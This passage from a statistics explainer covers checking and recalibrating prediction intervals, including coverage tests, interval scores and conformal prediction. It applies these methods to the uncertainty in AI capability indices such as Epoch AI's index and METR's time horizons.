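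It also helps to count misses above and below the interval separately. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) recommends measuring the coverage of each quantile because this shows which end of the interval is causing the miscoverage. Here there are 15 misses on each side, so the problem is not specific to one end.

### Subgroups and horizons

Sorting the days by how much their readings scatter separates quiet days, where the intervals cover 97 of 100 readings, from noisy days, where they cover 73 of 100. One noise variance does not suit both groups, and a Gaussian process with a single nugget has the same problem.

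The same can happen when overall coverage is right. Gneiting and colleagues discuss an example by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, in which a forecaster gives each task at random to one of three students. One student's forecasts are always half a standard deviation too high, another's are half a standard deviation too low, and the third's are correctly centred but have a standard deviation 30% too large. In 10,000 simulated forecasts, the 90% intervals covered 89.5% of outcomes, and the PIT histogram looked flat. The calculated coverage is 86% for each of the first two students and 97% for the third.

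The pooled figure can also hide differences between forecast horizons. In the drift-plus-noise example with a drift standard deviation of 0.3, suppose a forecaster pools the errors of 1-step and 48-step forecasts and uses one standard deviation for both. The nominal 95% intervals then cover 99.8% of outcomes at one step and 88% at 48 steps, for a combined 94%.

Inputs outside the range of the training data need a separate check. Haußmann and colleagues compared four methods on a simulated curve. All four had close to nominal coverage within the training range but were clearly off when the test included points beyond it. Cham, Tama and Wang (2026), in *Know When the Equation Is Wrong*, found the same with equations that a language model had proposed to fit scientific data. Several equations often fitted the data similarly well but diverged outside it. Intervals calibrated on held-out errors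 reached nominal coverage for inputs like those in training, but often failed to do so for inputs beyond that range.

The analyst should define the groups by things known before the observation, such as the day, the instrument, the inputs or the horizon. The simulations in the software paper *pintervals* (2026) also measure coverage within ranges of the outcome. That can be informative, but even perfect intervals cover the highest outcomes less often than they should, because those readings tend to have large positive noise.

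Small groups also give noisy coverage estimates. If an analyst tests 20 independent groups at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will fail even if every interval has the right coverage. A failure in one group is therefore more convincing if it appears again in new data.

### Misses that cluster in time

A model can have the right miss rate overall and still miss many times in a row when conditions change. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, objected that most earlier work tested only the overall rate, and proposed tests that also check whether misses are independent over time. The simplest compares the miss rate after a miss with the miss rate after a hit. The 199 pairs of neighbouring readings in the simulated data divide as follows.

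| | Next reading inside | Next reading outside | Miss rate of next reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading inside | 146 | 23 | 14% |
| Reading outside | 23 | 7 | 23% |

Write π₀ and π₁ for the miss rates after a hit and after a miss, π for the rate over all pairs, and n₀₁ for the number of hits followed by a miss, with the other counts named in the same way. The test statistic is twice the log-likelihood gained by allowing two rates:

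LR = 2[n₀₀ log(1 − π₀) + n₀₁ log π₀ + n₁₀ log(1 − π₁) + n₁₁ log π₁ − (n₀₀ + n₁₀) log(1 − π) − (n₀₁ + n₁₁) log π]

The test statistic is 1.7, below the 5% threshold of 3.84. The test does not detect the clustering because even on a noisy day only about a quarter of readings fall outside their intervals, so most misses are followed by a hit. Counting misses by day works better. The daily count has a variance of 2.48, almost twice the 1.28 expected if misses were independent, and a difference that large would occur by chance a little under 1% of the time.

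Adding Kupiec's statistic to Christoffersen's gives a joint test of the miss rate and independence, with a threshold of 5.99. If only one of the two is wrong, the joint test is weaker than the test for that one alone. Campbell gives the example of a limit that losses exceed 5% of the time, as intended, but 20% of the time on the day after an exceedance. With a year of daily data, the independence test detects this 56% of the time and the joint test 50%. Kupiec's test alone would have almost no chance of detecting it, because the overall rate is right.

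Campbell points out that a test that compares neighbouring days cannot detect a dependence on what happened a week earlier. A test based on the time between misses covers more patterns. In one setting it detected a faulty model 46% of the time, compared with 28% for the neighbour test. Clements and Taylor (2003), in *Evaluating interval forecasts of high-frequency financial data*, show that Christoffersen's neighbour test is inappropriate when the variance follows a regular cycle, as it does within a trading day.

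Correlations between PIT values can also fail to reveal the problem. Large errors cluster in time, but they are as likely to be positive as negative, so neighbouring PIT values are uncorrelated even though their squared distances from ½ are correlated. Gneiting and colleagues therefore plot the correlations of both.

Pooling the pairs from many short series can produce false clustering. If one series has a higher miss rate than another, a miss in the pooled data is more likely after another miss than after a hit, even if misses fall at random within each series. *Volatility in Prediction Markets* (2026) avoids this by comparing the number of consecutive misses in each series with the number expected if that series' misses fell in random order. If each day of the simulated data were its own series, this method would find no clustering, because only the miss rate differs between days. The model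 would still need a noise variance that can change from day to day.

### Why coverage is not enough

As Dewolf and colleagues point out, an interval that spans every possible outcome always passes a coverage test but carries no information. An analyst could even get exactly 95% coverage by giving an infinitely wide interval for 19 of every 20 predictions, chosen at random, and a single point for the other.

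Ordinary intervals can also have similar coverage but different widths. Gneiting and colleagues simulated a weather forecaster who knows the current state of the atmosphere and one who knows only the long-run climate. Both had flat PIT histograms, and their 90% intervals covered 90.0% and 90.7% of outcomes, but the climate forecaster's intervals were 41% wider.

The interval score combines width and coverage. For an interval from l to u with nominal level 1 − α, and an observation y, it is

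score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the nearer limit, if y is outside)

A lower interval score is better. For a 95% interval, α is 0.05, so each unit of distance between the interval and an observation outside it adds 40 to the score. The average score is lowest when the forecaster reports the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the true distribution, so exaggerating or understating the width doesn't improve it. *Optimal Forecast Reconciliation with Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) notes that coverage doesn't have this property.

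The table compares the analyst's interval with one wide enough for 95% coverage and one far too wide.

| Interval | Score if the error is 1 | Score if the error is 6 | Coverage | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction ± 3.7 | 7.4 | 99.4 | 85% | 16.7 |
| Prediction ± 5.5 | 11.0 | 31.0 | 95% | 13.7 |
| Prediction ± 20 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 100% | 40.0 |

For the error of 6, the narrow interval misses by 2.3, so its score is its width of 7.4 plus 40 times 2.3. The narrow interval scores better on most readings, but its few large penalties outweigh that gain.

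An analyst who knew which days were noisy could use ± 3.4 on quiet days and ± 6.5 on noisy ones. Coverage would again be 95%, but the average score would fall from 13.7 to 11.8. The score can therefore distinguish sets of intervals with the same coverage. Its penalties are designed for intervals that leave out equal probability on each side, so it is generally unsuitable for intervals that deliberately leave out more on one side. It also has the units of the data, so it is useful for comparing methods on the same observations but not across data sets.

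### Testing the noise variance on a grid

These checks show that the intervals are too narrow on noisy days, but not whether the noise variance itself is wrong. To test this, the analyst can fix the noise variance at several values in turn, refit the rest of the model each time, and plot held-out coverage and the interval score against the noise variance. In the simulated data, the least squares coefficients do not depend on the noise variance, so only the width of the intervals changes.

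| Noise variance held at | Coverage | Coverage on quiet days | Coverage on noisy days | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74% | 89% | 60% | 22.2 |
| 3.56 (maximum likelihood) | 85% | 97% | 73% | 16.7 |
| 5 (true average) | 90% | 99% | 81% | 14.7 |
| 7 | 94% | 99.7% | 88% | 13.8 |
| 8 | 95% | 99.9% | 90% | 13.7 |
| 12 | 98% | 100% | 96% | 14.6 |
| 20 | 99.6% | 100% | 99% | 17.7 |

Coverage reaches 95% at about 7.8, where the score is also lowest. The two agree here because every interval has the same width and the errors are symmetric. They can disagree in models where refitting also moves the predictions, such as Gaussian processes. The score is then the better guide because it includes prediction accuracy.

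The analyst then compares the best value with replicate measurements. Suppose they take 100 pairs of repeated readings, half on each kind of day. Half the average squared difference within pairs gives a noise variance estimate of 5.0, with a standard error of about 0.9. The maximum likelihood value of 3.56 is lower because the fit absorbed part of the noise. The best value is well above 5.0, so the interval must be missing something besides noise, mostly parameter uncertainty. If the analyst adds that term to the interval and repeats the grid search, the best value falls to about 5.6. The remaining gap comes from using one variance for both kinds of day. The analyst could also see this in the replicates, whose variance is about 1 on quiet days and 9 on noisy ones.

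If the best value is close to the replicate variance, the rest of the interval is probably about right. If it is far above, the interval probably leaves out parameter uncertainty or the model is wrong. If it is far below, the other terms in the interval may be too large, or the replicates may include a source of variation that the held-out readings lack.

The held-out data limit how precise this comparison can be. With 200 independent readings, two standard errors on either side of 95% coverage gives a range of about 92% to 98%, which in this example corresponds to noise variances from about 6 to 12. Correlation between readings from the same day widens the range.

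Analysts can choose other settings in the same way. *Convolution Smoothed Quantile Regression for XGBoost* (2026) minimises the interval score to choose the settings of a model built from many decision trees.

However, the analyst should not choose an interval width and report its coverage on the same held-out data. Suppose they take the narrowest single width that contains 190 of 200 independent held-out readings. Measured coverage is 95% by construction, but coverage of new readings averages 190/201, or 94.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points across held-out samples. With 20 readings, the narrowest width that contains 19 also has a measured coverage of 95%, but it covers only 19/21, or 90.5%, of new readings on average. The gap between measured and actual coverage grows if the analyst also uses the held-out data to choose between models or to set separate widths for several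 groups.

Avoiding this takes a third set of data. Cham and colleagues fitted their equations to 80% of the training observations and set the interval widths on the other 20%. They reserved two more data sets for the final test, one inside the training range and one beyond it. In the simulated data, the analyst could choose the noise variance on ten of the 20 held-out days and report coverage on the other ten. The split should be by whole days because readings from the same day share a noise level. At the best noise variance, coverage on the remaining 100 readings would have a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points.

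## Indices of AI capability

Nobody can measure an AI model's capability directly, so statisticians infer it from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. The interval they report depends on how much scores scatter around what capability alone would predict. Repeating a benchmark helps little in estimating that scatter, because it shows how much the model's answers vary from run to run, but not whether the model is unusually good at that kind of question.

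### From benchmark scores to one number

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from 41 benchmarks on one scale. The index gives each AI model m a capability C, and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score, between 0 and 1, follows an S-shaped curve:

μ = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

An AI model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the expected score rises with capability. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, the expected score rises from 20% to 80% over about 35 index points. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, the same rise takes about 13.

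The fit estimates all capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so two AI models that never took the same benchmark can still be compared through other models that took the benchmarks of both. For the same reason, as Epoch AI notes, an AI model's value can shift slightly when new data arrive for other models.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, acknowledges that no single number captures capability but uses one for simplicity. Anything the number doesn't capture, such as a special talent for coding, is treated as noise.

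### Noise that shrinks near 0% and 100%

In 2026 Epoch AI moved the index to a Bayesian model, which treats each observed score as a draw from a Beta distribution, a family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1. Each benchmark has its own noise level σ, the standard deviation of scores when the expected score is 50%. The two parameters of the Beta distribution are μφ and (1 − μ)φ, where

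φ = (1 − 4σ²) / (4σ²)

The variance of such a distribution is μ(1 − μ)/(φ + 1), and φ + 1 equals 1/(4σ²), so

standard deviation of a score = 2σ√(μ(1 − μ))

With σ = 0.1, scores scatter by 10 percentage points around an expected score of 50%, by 6 points around 90% and by 2 points around 99%. The smaller scatter near 100% is reasonable because scores can't exceed 100%.

Finding the single most probable set of values would have the same weakness as training a neural network on the Gaussian loss. Each AI model has its own capability, so the capabilities could be set to reproduce every score on one benchmark exactly, and the estimated noise for that benchmark could then shrink towards zero. Averaging over the posterior mostly prevents this, because an exact fit requires each capability to take one precise value, and such a narrow range of values has little probability.

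A shared prior gives further protection. Under this prior, the logarithms of the benchmarks' noise levels are normally distributed around a common centre, and the fit estimates both the centre and the spread from all the scores. Before any data, the centre is most likely near 0.1 and the spread near 0.5, so a typical benchmark is noisier or quieter than the centre by a factor of about 1.6. A benchmark with few scores therefore gets a noise level close to the common one, while the noise level of a benchmark with many scores depends mostly on its own scores.

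Suppose the centre is 0.10, the spread is 0.5, and the residuals on one benchmark suggest a noise level of 0.04. If that estimate has five degrees of freedom, it gets roughly two thirds of the weight on the logarithmic scale, and the pooled value is about 0.054. With 20 degrees of freedom, it gets 90% of the weight. Pooling works well if the estimate was low only by chance. If the benchmark's noise really is low, the pooled value is too high and the intervals are somewhat too wide.

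### Intervals on an anchored scale

Epoch AI reports each AI model's posterior mean and a 90% interval from the posterior's 5th to 95th percentile. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the Bayesian model gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between AI models.

Separate intervals are a poor basis for comparison. Epoch AI's table of successive record holders lists these 90% intervals:

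| AI model | Release | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6 to 147.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |

The widths run from 2.8 to 5.1 points, or about two to four months of progress at the 14 points a year that the same page gives for reasoning models. The last three intervals overlap in sequence, but this doesn't settle whether Gemini 2.5 Pro is more capable than o1. If both models took the same benchmark and the fit misestimates its difficulty, both capability estimates shift in the same direction and the gap between them hardly changes. A Bayesian fit accounts for these shared errors, and the share of its posterior draws in which one capability exceeds the other is the probability that the first model is more capable.

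The scale also affects the new intervals. After fitting, Epoch AI maps every posterior draw onto a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet is exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150. The scores of these two anchor models therefore have no uncertainty, and every other interval describes a position relative to them. Uncertainty about the distance between the anchors has a larger effect on scores farther from them. If the fit underestimates that distance by 5%, a model that should be at 140 moves by half a point, and one that should be at 174 moves by 2.3 points. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, a record when Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported it in *The Epoch Brief*. Its interval therefore has to include more of this scale error than an interval for a model between the anchors.

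### Capability from a single score

A simpler model treats a benchmark as a sensor. Given one score, it reads the capability off the S-shaped curve and converts the benchmark's noise into index points by dividing by the slope of the curve at that score:

standard deviation of C = noise standard deviation / (αμ(1 − μ))

The noise is normal, and its standard deviation is estimated from the residuals of the fitted index and is the same at every score. A score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, gives 161.6 ± 0.75 index points. A score of 95% gives 176 ± 4, with more uncertainty because the curve is much flatter there. These figures imply a slope of about 0.2 and a noise standard deviation of just under 4 percentage points.

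The ± 0.75 is one standard deviation, so that range contains the true value only 68% of the time, even if everything else is right. A 95% interval would be about ± 1.5, which would also be too narrow.

The residuals are computed from the same scores used to fit the model, so they understate the noise. If each AI model has six scores, estimating its capability alone uses up a sixth of the degrees of freedom. By the least squares formula, the residual standard deviation is then about 9% too low, and 95% intervals cover only about 93% of new scores. Estimating the benchmarks' slopes and difficulties uses up more degrees of freedom.

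The larger omission is uncertainty about the benchmark. The sensor calculation treats the slope and difficulty as known, but any error in the difficulty shifts the capability estimate by the same amount. If the difficulty has a standard error of 1 point, the true standard deviation of the capability estimate is 1.25 rather than 0.75, and a nominal 95% interval covers 76%. With a standard error of 2 points, it covers 51%. The data determine difficulty least precisely for hard benchmarks on which few AI models have scored well. The Bayesian index includes this uncertainty because it estimates difficulties and capabilities together.

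The two models also differ at high scores. In Epoch AI's formula, noise shrinks as scores approach 100%, so a score of 95% would locate the same AI model to within ± 1.7 points, rather than the ± 4 points given by constant noise. Constant noise is the less realistic assumption, because real scores scatter less near the ends of the range.

Neither approach accounts for errors that several benchmarks share. An AI model that is unusually good at coding will beat its expected score on every coding benchmark. If the errors on four coding benchmarks have a correlation of 0.3, the four carry about as much information as two independent benchmarks. Treating them as four independent benchmarks makes the interval's standard deviation about 30% too low.

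### Four skills instead of one

Most people solve abstract visual puzzles almost perfectly and do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models do the reverse. A single scale can't represent both orderings, so a September 2026 extension of the index estimates four abilities for each AI model and each group of human test-takers: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work on long tasks, and performance on older question-answering benchmarks. It keeps the Beta noise, with a separate noise level for each benchmark.

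Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, about six per test-taker. Without further assumptions, repeated fits produced different sets of skills. The extension therefore adds two priors: human experts must be at least as good as generalists on every skill, and a new release in a family of AI models should usually improve on the previous one.

When scores are left out one at a time, the four-skill version predicts them far better than the single index does, with a log predictive score about 1,000 higher (standard error 33). However, its PIT histogram has a hump in the middle, which suggests that its intervals are too wide, even though the fit estimates every noise level.

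Estimating the noise variance does not always lead to undercoverage. The noise term also absorbs errors in the fit of the S-shaped curve, much as a fitted nugget absorbs misfit in a Gaussian process, and a shared prior can keep the noise estimate higher than a benchmark with little noise would need.

A second possible explanation for the hump is that each predictive distribution came from a fit that included the score it describes. Such a fit has already moved towards that score, as a least squares fit does at its training inputs. With four abilities per test-taker and about six scores, leverage could easily be 0.5. The residuals would then be 58% as wide as the predictive distributions, and the middle two of ten bins would hold 34% of the scores instead of 20%, even if the intervals were exactly right for new scores. Separating the two explanations requires a histogram of held-out scores.

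Wide intervals for scores also don't guarantee good intervals for abilities. Four of the ten runs placed the human groups an average of 2.7 units lower on the agentic skill than the other six did, and fit the scores equally well. For comparison, in the forecasts based on this index, an AI model's ability counts as well estimated when its posterior standard deviation is below 0.33. An interval taken only from the six majority runs leaves out the largest uncertainty about how AI models compare with people at agentic work.

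### Scores of exactly 100%

The Beta distribution cannot produce a score of exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI moves scores outside the range 0.001 to 0.999 to the nearer limit before fitting. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the index depends on this choice.

When (1 − μ)φ is less than 1, the Beta density rises without limit as the score approaches 100%. With σ = 0.1, this happens once the expected score μ is above 95.8%. A perfect score would then have infinite likelihood if scores were not clipped, so the analyst's choice of clipping limit determines how strongly a perfect score favours very high capability.

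The next table gives the expected score that makes one perfect score, considered alone, most probable on a benchmark with σ = 0.1. The last two columns convert that expected score into index points above the benchmark's difficulty, using the slopes of ARC-AGI and WeirdML.

| Value used for a score of 100% | Best-fitting expected score | Points above difficulty, slope 0.21 | Points above difficulty, slope 0.08 |
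|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 97.4% | 17 | 45 |
| 0.999 | 98.8% | 21 | 55 |
| 0.9999 | 99.3% | 23 | 61 |

Moving the limit from 0.999 to 0.9999 changes the score by less than 0.1 percentage points but raises the implied capability by 2 points at the steeper slope and 6 at the shallower one. The effect is larger for less noisy benchmarks. With σ = 0.04 and a slope of 0.21, the same change adds 3.4 points, more than the full width of o1's published interval.

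An AI model's other scores limit how far clipped scores can distort its estimated capability. Epoch AI includes an AI model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, where clipping has no direct effect. This distortion should be worst for AI models with just over four such scores and several perfect ones.

Using one limit for all benchmarks also ignores how many questions each one has. An AI model that answers 94% of questions correctly in the long run has about a one in 20 chance of a perfect score on 50 questions. To have the same chance on 1,000 questions, a model would need a long-run rate of 99.7%. A noise model that included the number of questions could treat the two perfect scores differently and would need no clipping.

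### Human completion times treated as exact

METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, expresses capability in units of human time. It has about 230 tasks, mostly in software, and a length t for each, which is the time a skilled person needs. The probability that an AI model succeeds at a task follows another S-shaped curve:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

The fit estimates h and β for each AI model. The curve crosses 50% at length h, so h is called the 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β), is shorter.

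The task lengths are uncertain. For some tasks, one or more people have been timed working through the task, and METR takes the geometric mean of their times. For the rest, a researcher estimates the length. The standard fit treats both the timed and the estimated lengths as exact, which amounts to fixing their noise variance at zero.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis of these data, makes the same assumption, and its author says that the credible intervals are too narrow as a result. The reanalysis models each task's difficulty as a function of its length plus a random deviation, and compares four shapes for the growth of ability over time, which fit the data about equally well. The 95% interval for the date when the 50% horizon reaches 125 years is June 2031 to October 2033 under exponential growth, and July 2028 to March 2032 under one form of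 faster-than-exponential growth. Neither interval includes the uncertainty about which shape is right or the errors in the human times.

This model wrongly counts part of the timing error as variation in task difficulty. If a two-hour task has a recorded length of six hours, it looks surprisingly easy for its length, and the fit attributes that to the random deviation in difficulty. The estimated spread of difficulty is then too large. The same problem arises in meta-analysis, where any noise missing from the subtraction counts as real variation.

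The inflated spread affects the 80% horizon most. If an AI model solves every task below some difficulty and none above it, and the true difficulty of tasks of a given length has a standard deviation of 1 on the natural log scale, the model's 80% horizon is 43% of its 50% horizon. Timing errors with a standard deviation of 1.05 raise the apparent spread to 1.45 and lower the 80% horizon to 30% of the 50% horizon.

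For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's original 80% horizon was about 15 minutes, and the reanalysis gives 0.8 minutes for a randomly chosen task. Barry, who also does statistical work for METR, suggested in a reply that noisy guesses of task length explain part of the discrepancy. Barry added that only about five of the 30 longest tasks had a measured human time. Barry's own Bayesian model handles tasks with guessed lengths separately, and its 80% horizons for leading AI models are about twice as long as METR's.

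### How noisy the human times are

METR estimated the noise in task times in March 2026. It used tasks that several people had completed to measure how much times vary between people, and tasks with both a guess and a measured time to measure how far off the guesses are. On the natural log scale, the standard deviation is 0.78 for one person's time and 1.05 for a guess. For the geometric mean of three people's times, it is 0.45, which is a factor of about 1.6 in either direction. The factor for a guess is about 2.9. Barry had earlier recalled that only 60% of guesses fall within a factor of three of the measured time, which implies a standard deviation closer to 1.3.

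These figures assume lognormal noise, but the raw human times have heavier tails, and a Student's t distribution fits their logarithms clearly better. Some recorded lengths will therefore be further off than the standard deviations suggest.

Noise in the task lengths biases the horizons as well as making them more uncertain. The tasks with the longest recorded lengths are disproportionately ones whose lengths were overestimated, so the 50% horizon of an AI model near the top of the range is probably too high. To estimate this bias, METR added further noise of known size to the lengths, refitted the curves, and extrapolated the trend in the horizon back to zero noise. This method is called SIMEX, for simulation and extrapolation. The table shows the result for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time.

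| Success curve | 50% horizon, lengths treated as exact | 50% horizon, adjusted for noise |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours |
| Standard, with at most 99.5% success | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours |
| One slope for all AI models | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours |
| Weibull curve | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours |

Before the adjustment, the four curves differ by up to 3.6 hours. Afterwards they differ by at most about an hour, which suggests that most of the gap came from their different sensitivity to the same errors in task length. But the adjustment is very uncertain. When METR added as much noise to the task lengths as they already contain, the horizon rose by anywhere from 0% to 150%.

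METR's published interval for Opus 4.6 is much wider than this correction. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours and attributes its width to the small number of long tasks and the nearly saturated benchmark. METR obtains such intervals by repeatedly resampling task families, tasks and attempts from the data and refitting the curve. Random errors in the task lengths add to the width, because each redrawn task keeps its error. The bias does not, because the lengths of the long tasks are exaggerated in every redrawn dataset, so the interval may contain the true value and still be centred several hours too high.

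Fitting the wrong curve can mislead in the same way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that difficulty is linear in the logarithm of the time humans take. With 228 tasks and 26 AI models, the fitted relationship is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots alongside the horizons, particularly as benchmarks add longer tasks. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), has an appendix of such diagnostics and another on difficulty estimates and human baselines. It also reports that AI R&D-relevant capabilities are getting harder to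 measure.

### Predicting held-out scores

We can't observe an AI model's true capability to check an interval against it, but we can compare a predicted score with the actual one. METR tested its success curves this way. It left out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted a model's curve on the rest, and predicted the model's success rate on the omitted family. Leaving out whole families matters for the same reason as splitting the simulated readings by whole days.

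The curve with one slope for all AI models predicted best by both squared error and likelihood. METR first pulled each AI model's slope towards the average, and predictions kept improving as the pull grew stronger, up to the limit where all slopes are equal. Estimating a separate slope for each AI model evidently added more error than ignoring any real differences in slope. But squared error and likelihood do not measure how often an 80% interval would contain the result.

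For the Epoch index, an interval for a new score must account for both the benchmark's noise and the uncertainty about the AI model's capability. The table gives the coverage of nominal 80% intervals for the score of an AI model with an expected score of 50% and a 90% capability interval four points wide, on a benchmark with σ = 0.1. The curve is steepest at an expected score of 50%, where an error of one index point changes the expected score by a quarter of the slope. The calculation uses a normal approximation and treats the benchmark's slope and difficulty as known.

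| What the 80% interval includes | Coverage, slope 0.08 | Coverage, slope 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise and capability uncertainty | 80% | 80% |
| Both, with the noise level estimated 20% too low | 70% | 73% |
| Noise only | 79% | 72% |
| Capability uncertainty only | 24% | 51% |

When it includes both the uncertainty in capability and the noise, the interval is the expected score plus or minus 13 percentage points at the shallow slope and 15 at the steep one. Putting only the two ends of the published 90% interval for capability through the S-shaped curve leaves out the noise, as in the last row. At the shallow slope, the resulting interval is ± 4 points, and about 70% of new scores would fall outside it.

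## Recalibrating intervals on held-out errors

An analyst whose intervals fail the check on held-out data doesn't have to refit the model. Several repairs keep the predictions and use the held-out errors to reset only the width. In the earlier example of a simulated instrument with quiet and noisy days, the fitted noise standard deviation is 1.89, and the nominal 95% intervals of ± 3.7 cover 85% of new readings.

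### Variance scaling

Variance scaling, the repair that Jordahn and colleagues applied to their networks, multiplies every predicted variance by the mean squared standardised error on held-out data. Suppose the analyst takes one reading from each of 19 held-out days, divides each error by 1.89, and sorts the results by size:

0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.6, 1.8, 2.1, 2.4, 3.4

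Their squares average 1.97. The standard deviation therefore grows by √1.97, or 1.40, and the interval becomes ± 5.2.

Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging*, applied this to three kinds of network on four medical tasks, such as estimating a child's age from a scan of the hand. Every network's standard deviation had to be multiplied by a factor between 1.3 and 4.0. One age network's nominal 90% intervals contained only about 50% of the true ages. Its factor was 2.54, and the coverage formula gives 48% for intervals that are too narrow by that much. Stopping training early would also have kept the variance from shrinking, but would have made the predictions less accurate.

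The method still takes the multiplier, such as 1.96, from the normal distribution, so in the simulated data no single scaling factor gives the right coverage at every nominal level. The table's values are for a large held-out set.

| Nominal level | Normal multiplier | Multiplier after variance scaling | Coverage after variance scaling | Multiplier that gives the nominal level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
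| 50% | 0.67 | 0.95 | 55% | 0.83 |
| 90% | 1.64 | 2.31 | 90% | 2.32 |
| 95% | 1.96 | 2.75 | 94% | 2.90 |
| 99% | 2.58 | 3.61 | 98% | 4.09 |

Laves and colleagues saw a similar pattern. After scaling, the 99% intervals contained about 99% of the test values on every task, but some intervals at lower levels were too wide.

The scaling factor also has sampling error. If it is estimated from 19 normally distributed errors, coverage after scaling is 93.5%, the same as for a plug-in interval from twenty repeated readings. Replacing 1.96 with the t multiplier for 19 degrees of freedom restores 95% coverage.

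More flexible versions can correct more than the overall scale. Pernot (2023), in *Can bin-wise scaling improve consistency and adaptivity of prediction uncertainty*, studies a version with a separate factor for each range of predicted uncertainty or of an input. *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation in Atomistic Machine Learning* (2024) describes isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from nominal to observed levels and does not require normal errors. Flexible methods can do worse when held-out data are scarce. Laves and colleagues also tried a small neural network for recalibration, and on their smallest dataset, with 600 calibration images, it appeared to overfit and did worse than the single factor.

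### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction drops the normal distribution and takes the multiplier directly from the ranked errors:

1. Fit the model on the training data only.
2. Calculate the size of the standardised error for each of n other observations, called the calibration set.
3. Sort these sizes and take the one at rank 0.95(n + 1), rounded up.
4. Use it in place of 1.96.

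For a 95% interval from the 19 errors above, the rank is 0.95 × 20 = 19, so the multiplier is the largest error, 3.4, and the interval is ± 6.4. For a 90% interval, the rank is 18, the multiplier is 2.4 and the interval is ± 4.5.

If the new reading comes from the same process as the 19 calibration readings, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 20 errors. It is therefore the largest one time in 20. The other 19 times, it is no larger than the largest calibration error, so the interval contains the reading.

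The coverage guarantee requires the calibration and new observations to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but ten calibration readings from one day and a new reading from another day with a different noise level are not. Under exchangeability, average coverage is at least 95%, regardless of how good the model is. If no two errors are equal, it is also at most 95% plus 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration observations. *Moment-Calibrated Conformal Prediction with Side Information* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) restates this result.

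With 18 calibration points, the rank would be 0.95 × 19 = 18.05, which rounds up to 19, but there are only 18 errors. Only an infinitely wide interval then keeps the guarantee. A finite 95% interval therefore needs at least 19 calibration points, a 90% interval 9 and a 99% interval 99.

The "+ 1" in the conformal rank matters in small samples. With 20 held-out points, the rank is 20 and average coverage is 20/21, or 95.2%. Intervals just wide enough to contain 19 of those points would have average coverage of 19/21, or 90.5%.

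Observations held out for calibration cannot be used to fit the model. In simulations of linear regression with 100 to 2,000 observations, *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction* (2026) found the shortest 90% intervals when the training and calibration sets were about equal in size. A model with many parameters can need a larger share for fitting, because its error variance rises quickly as the training set shrinks.

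An alternative, the jackknife+, refits the model once without each observation instead of setting data aside. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) gives its weaker guarantee. A nominal 95% interval has at least 90% coverage, and reaches 95% if the fit is stable, meaning that leaving out one observation hardly changes it.

### What a bad noise estimate costs

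If the model uses one noise variance for all inputs and that variance does not influence the predictions, its value has no effect on conformal intervals. Halving the standard deviation doubles every standardised error, so the multiplier doubles and the interval stays the same. Fixing the variance at a wrong value therefore gives the same intervals as estimating it badly. This need not hold for a Gaussian process, where the noise variance influences the predictions.

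Recalibration does not cancel errors in the modeled pattern of the noise. The next table gives 95% conformal intervals for the simulated instrument under three noise models, again with plenty of calibration data.

| Noise model | Interval on quiet days | Interval on noisy days | Coverage, quiet days | Coverage, noisy days | Overall coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right standard deviation for each kind of day | ± 3.4 | ± 6.5 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
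| One standard deviation for all days | ± 5.5 | ± 5.5 | 99.8% | 90% | 95% |
| The two standard deviations swapped | ± 10.4 | ± 5.5 | 100% | 90% | 95% |

After recalibration, overall coverage is 95% even when the model swaps the noise levels of quiet and noisy days. But the intervals are then 60% wider on average than with the right noise model, and on noisy days they still miss twice as often as they should.

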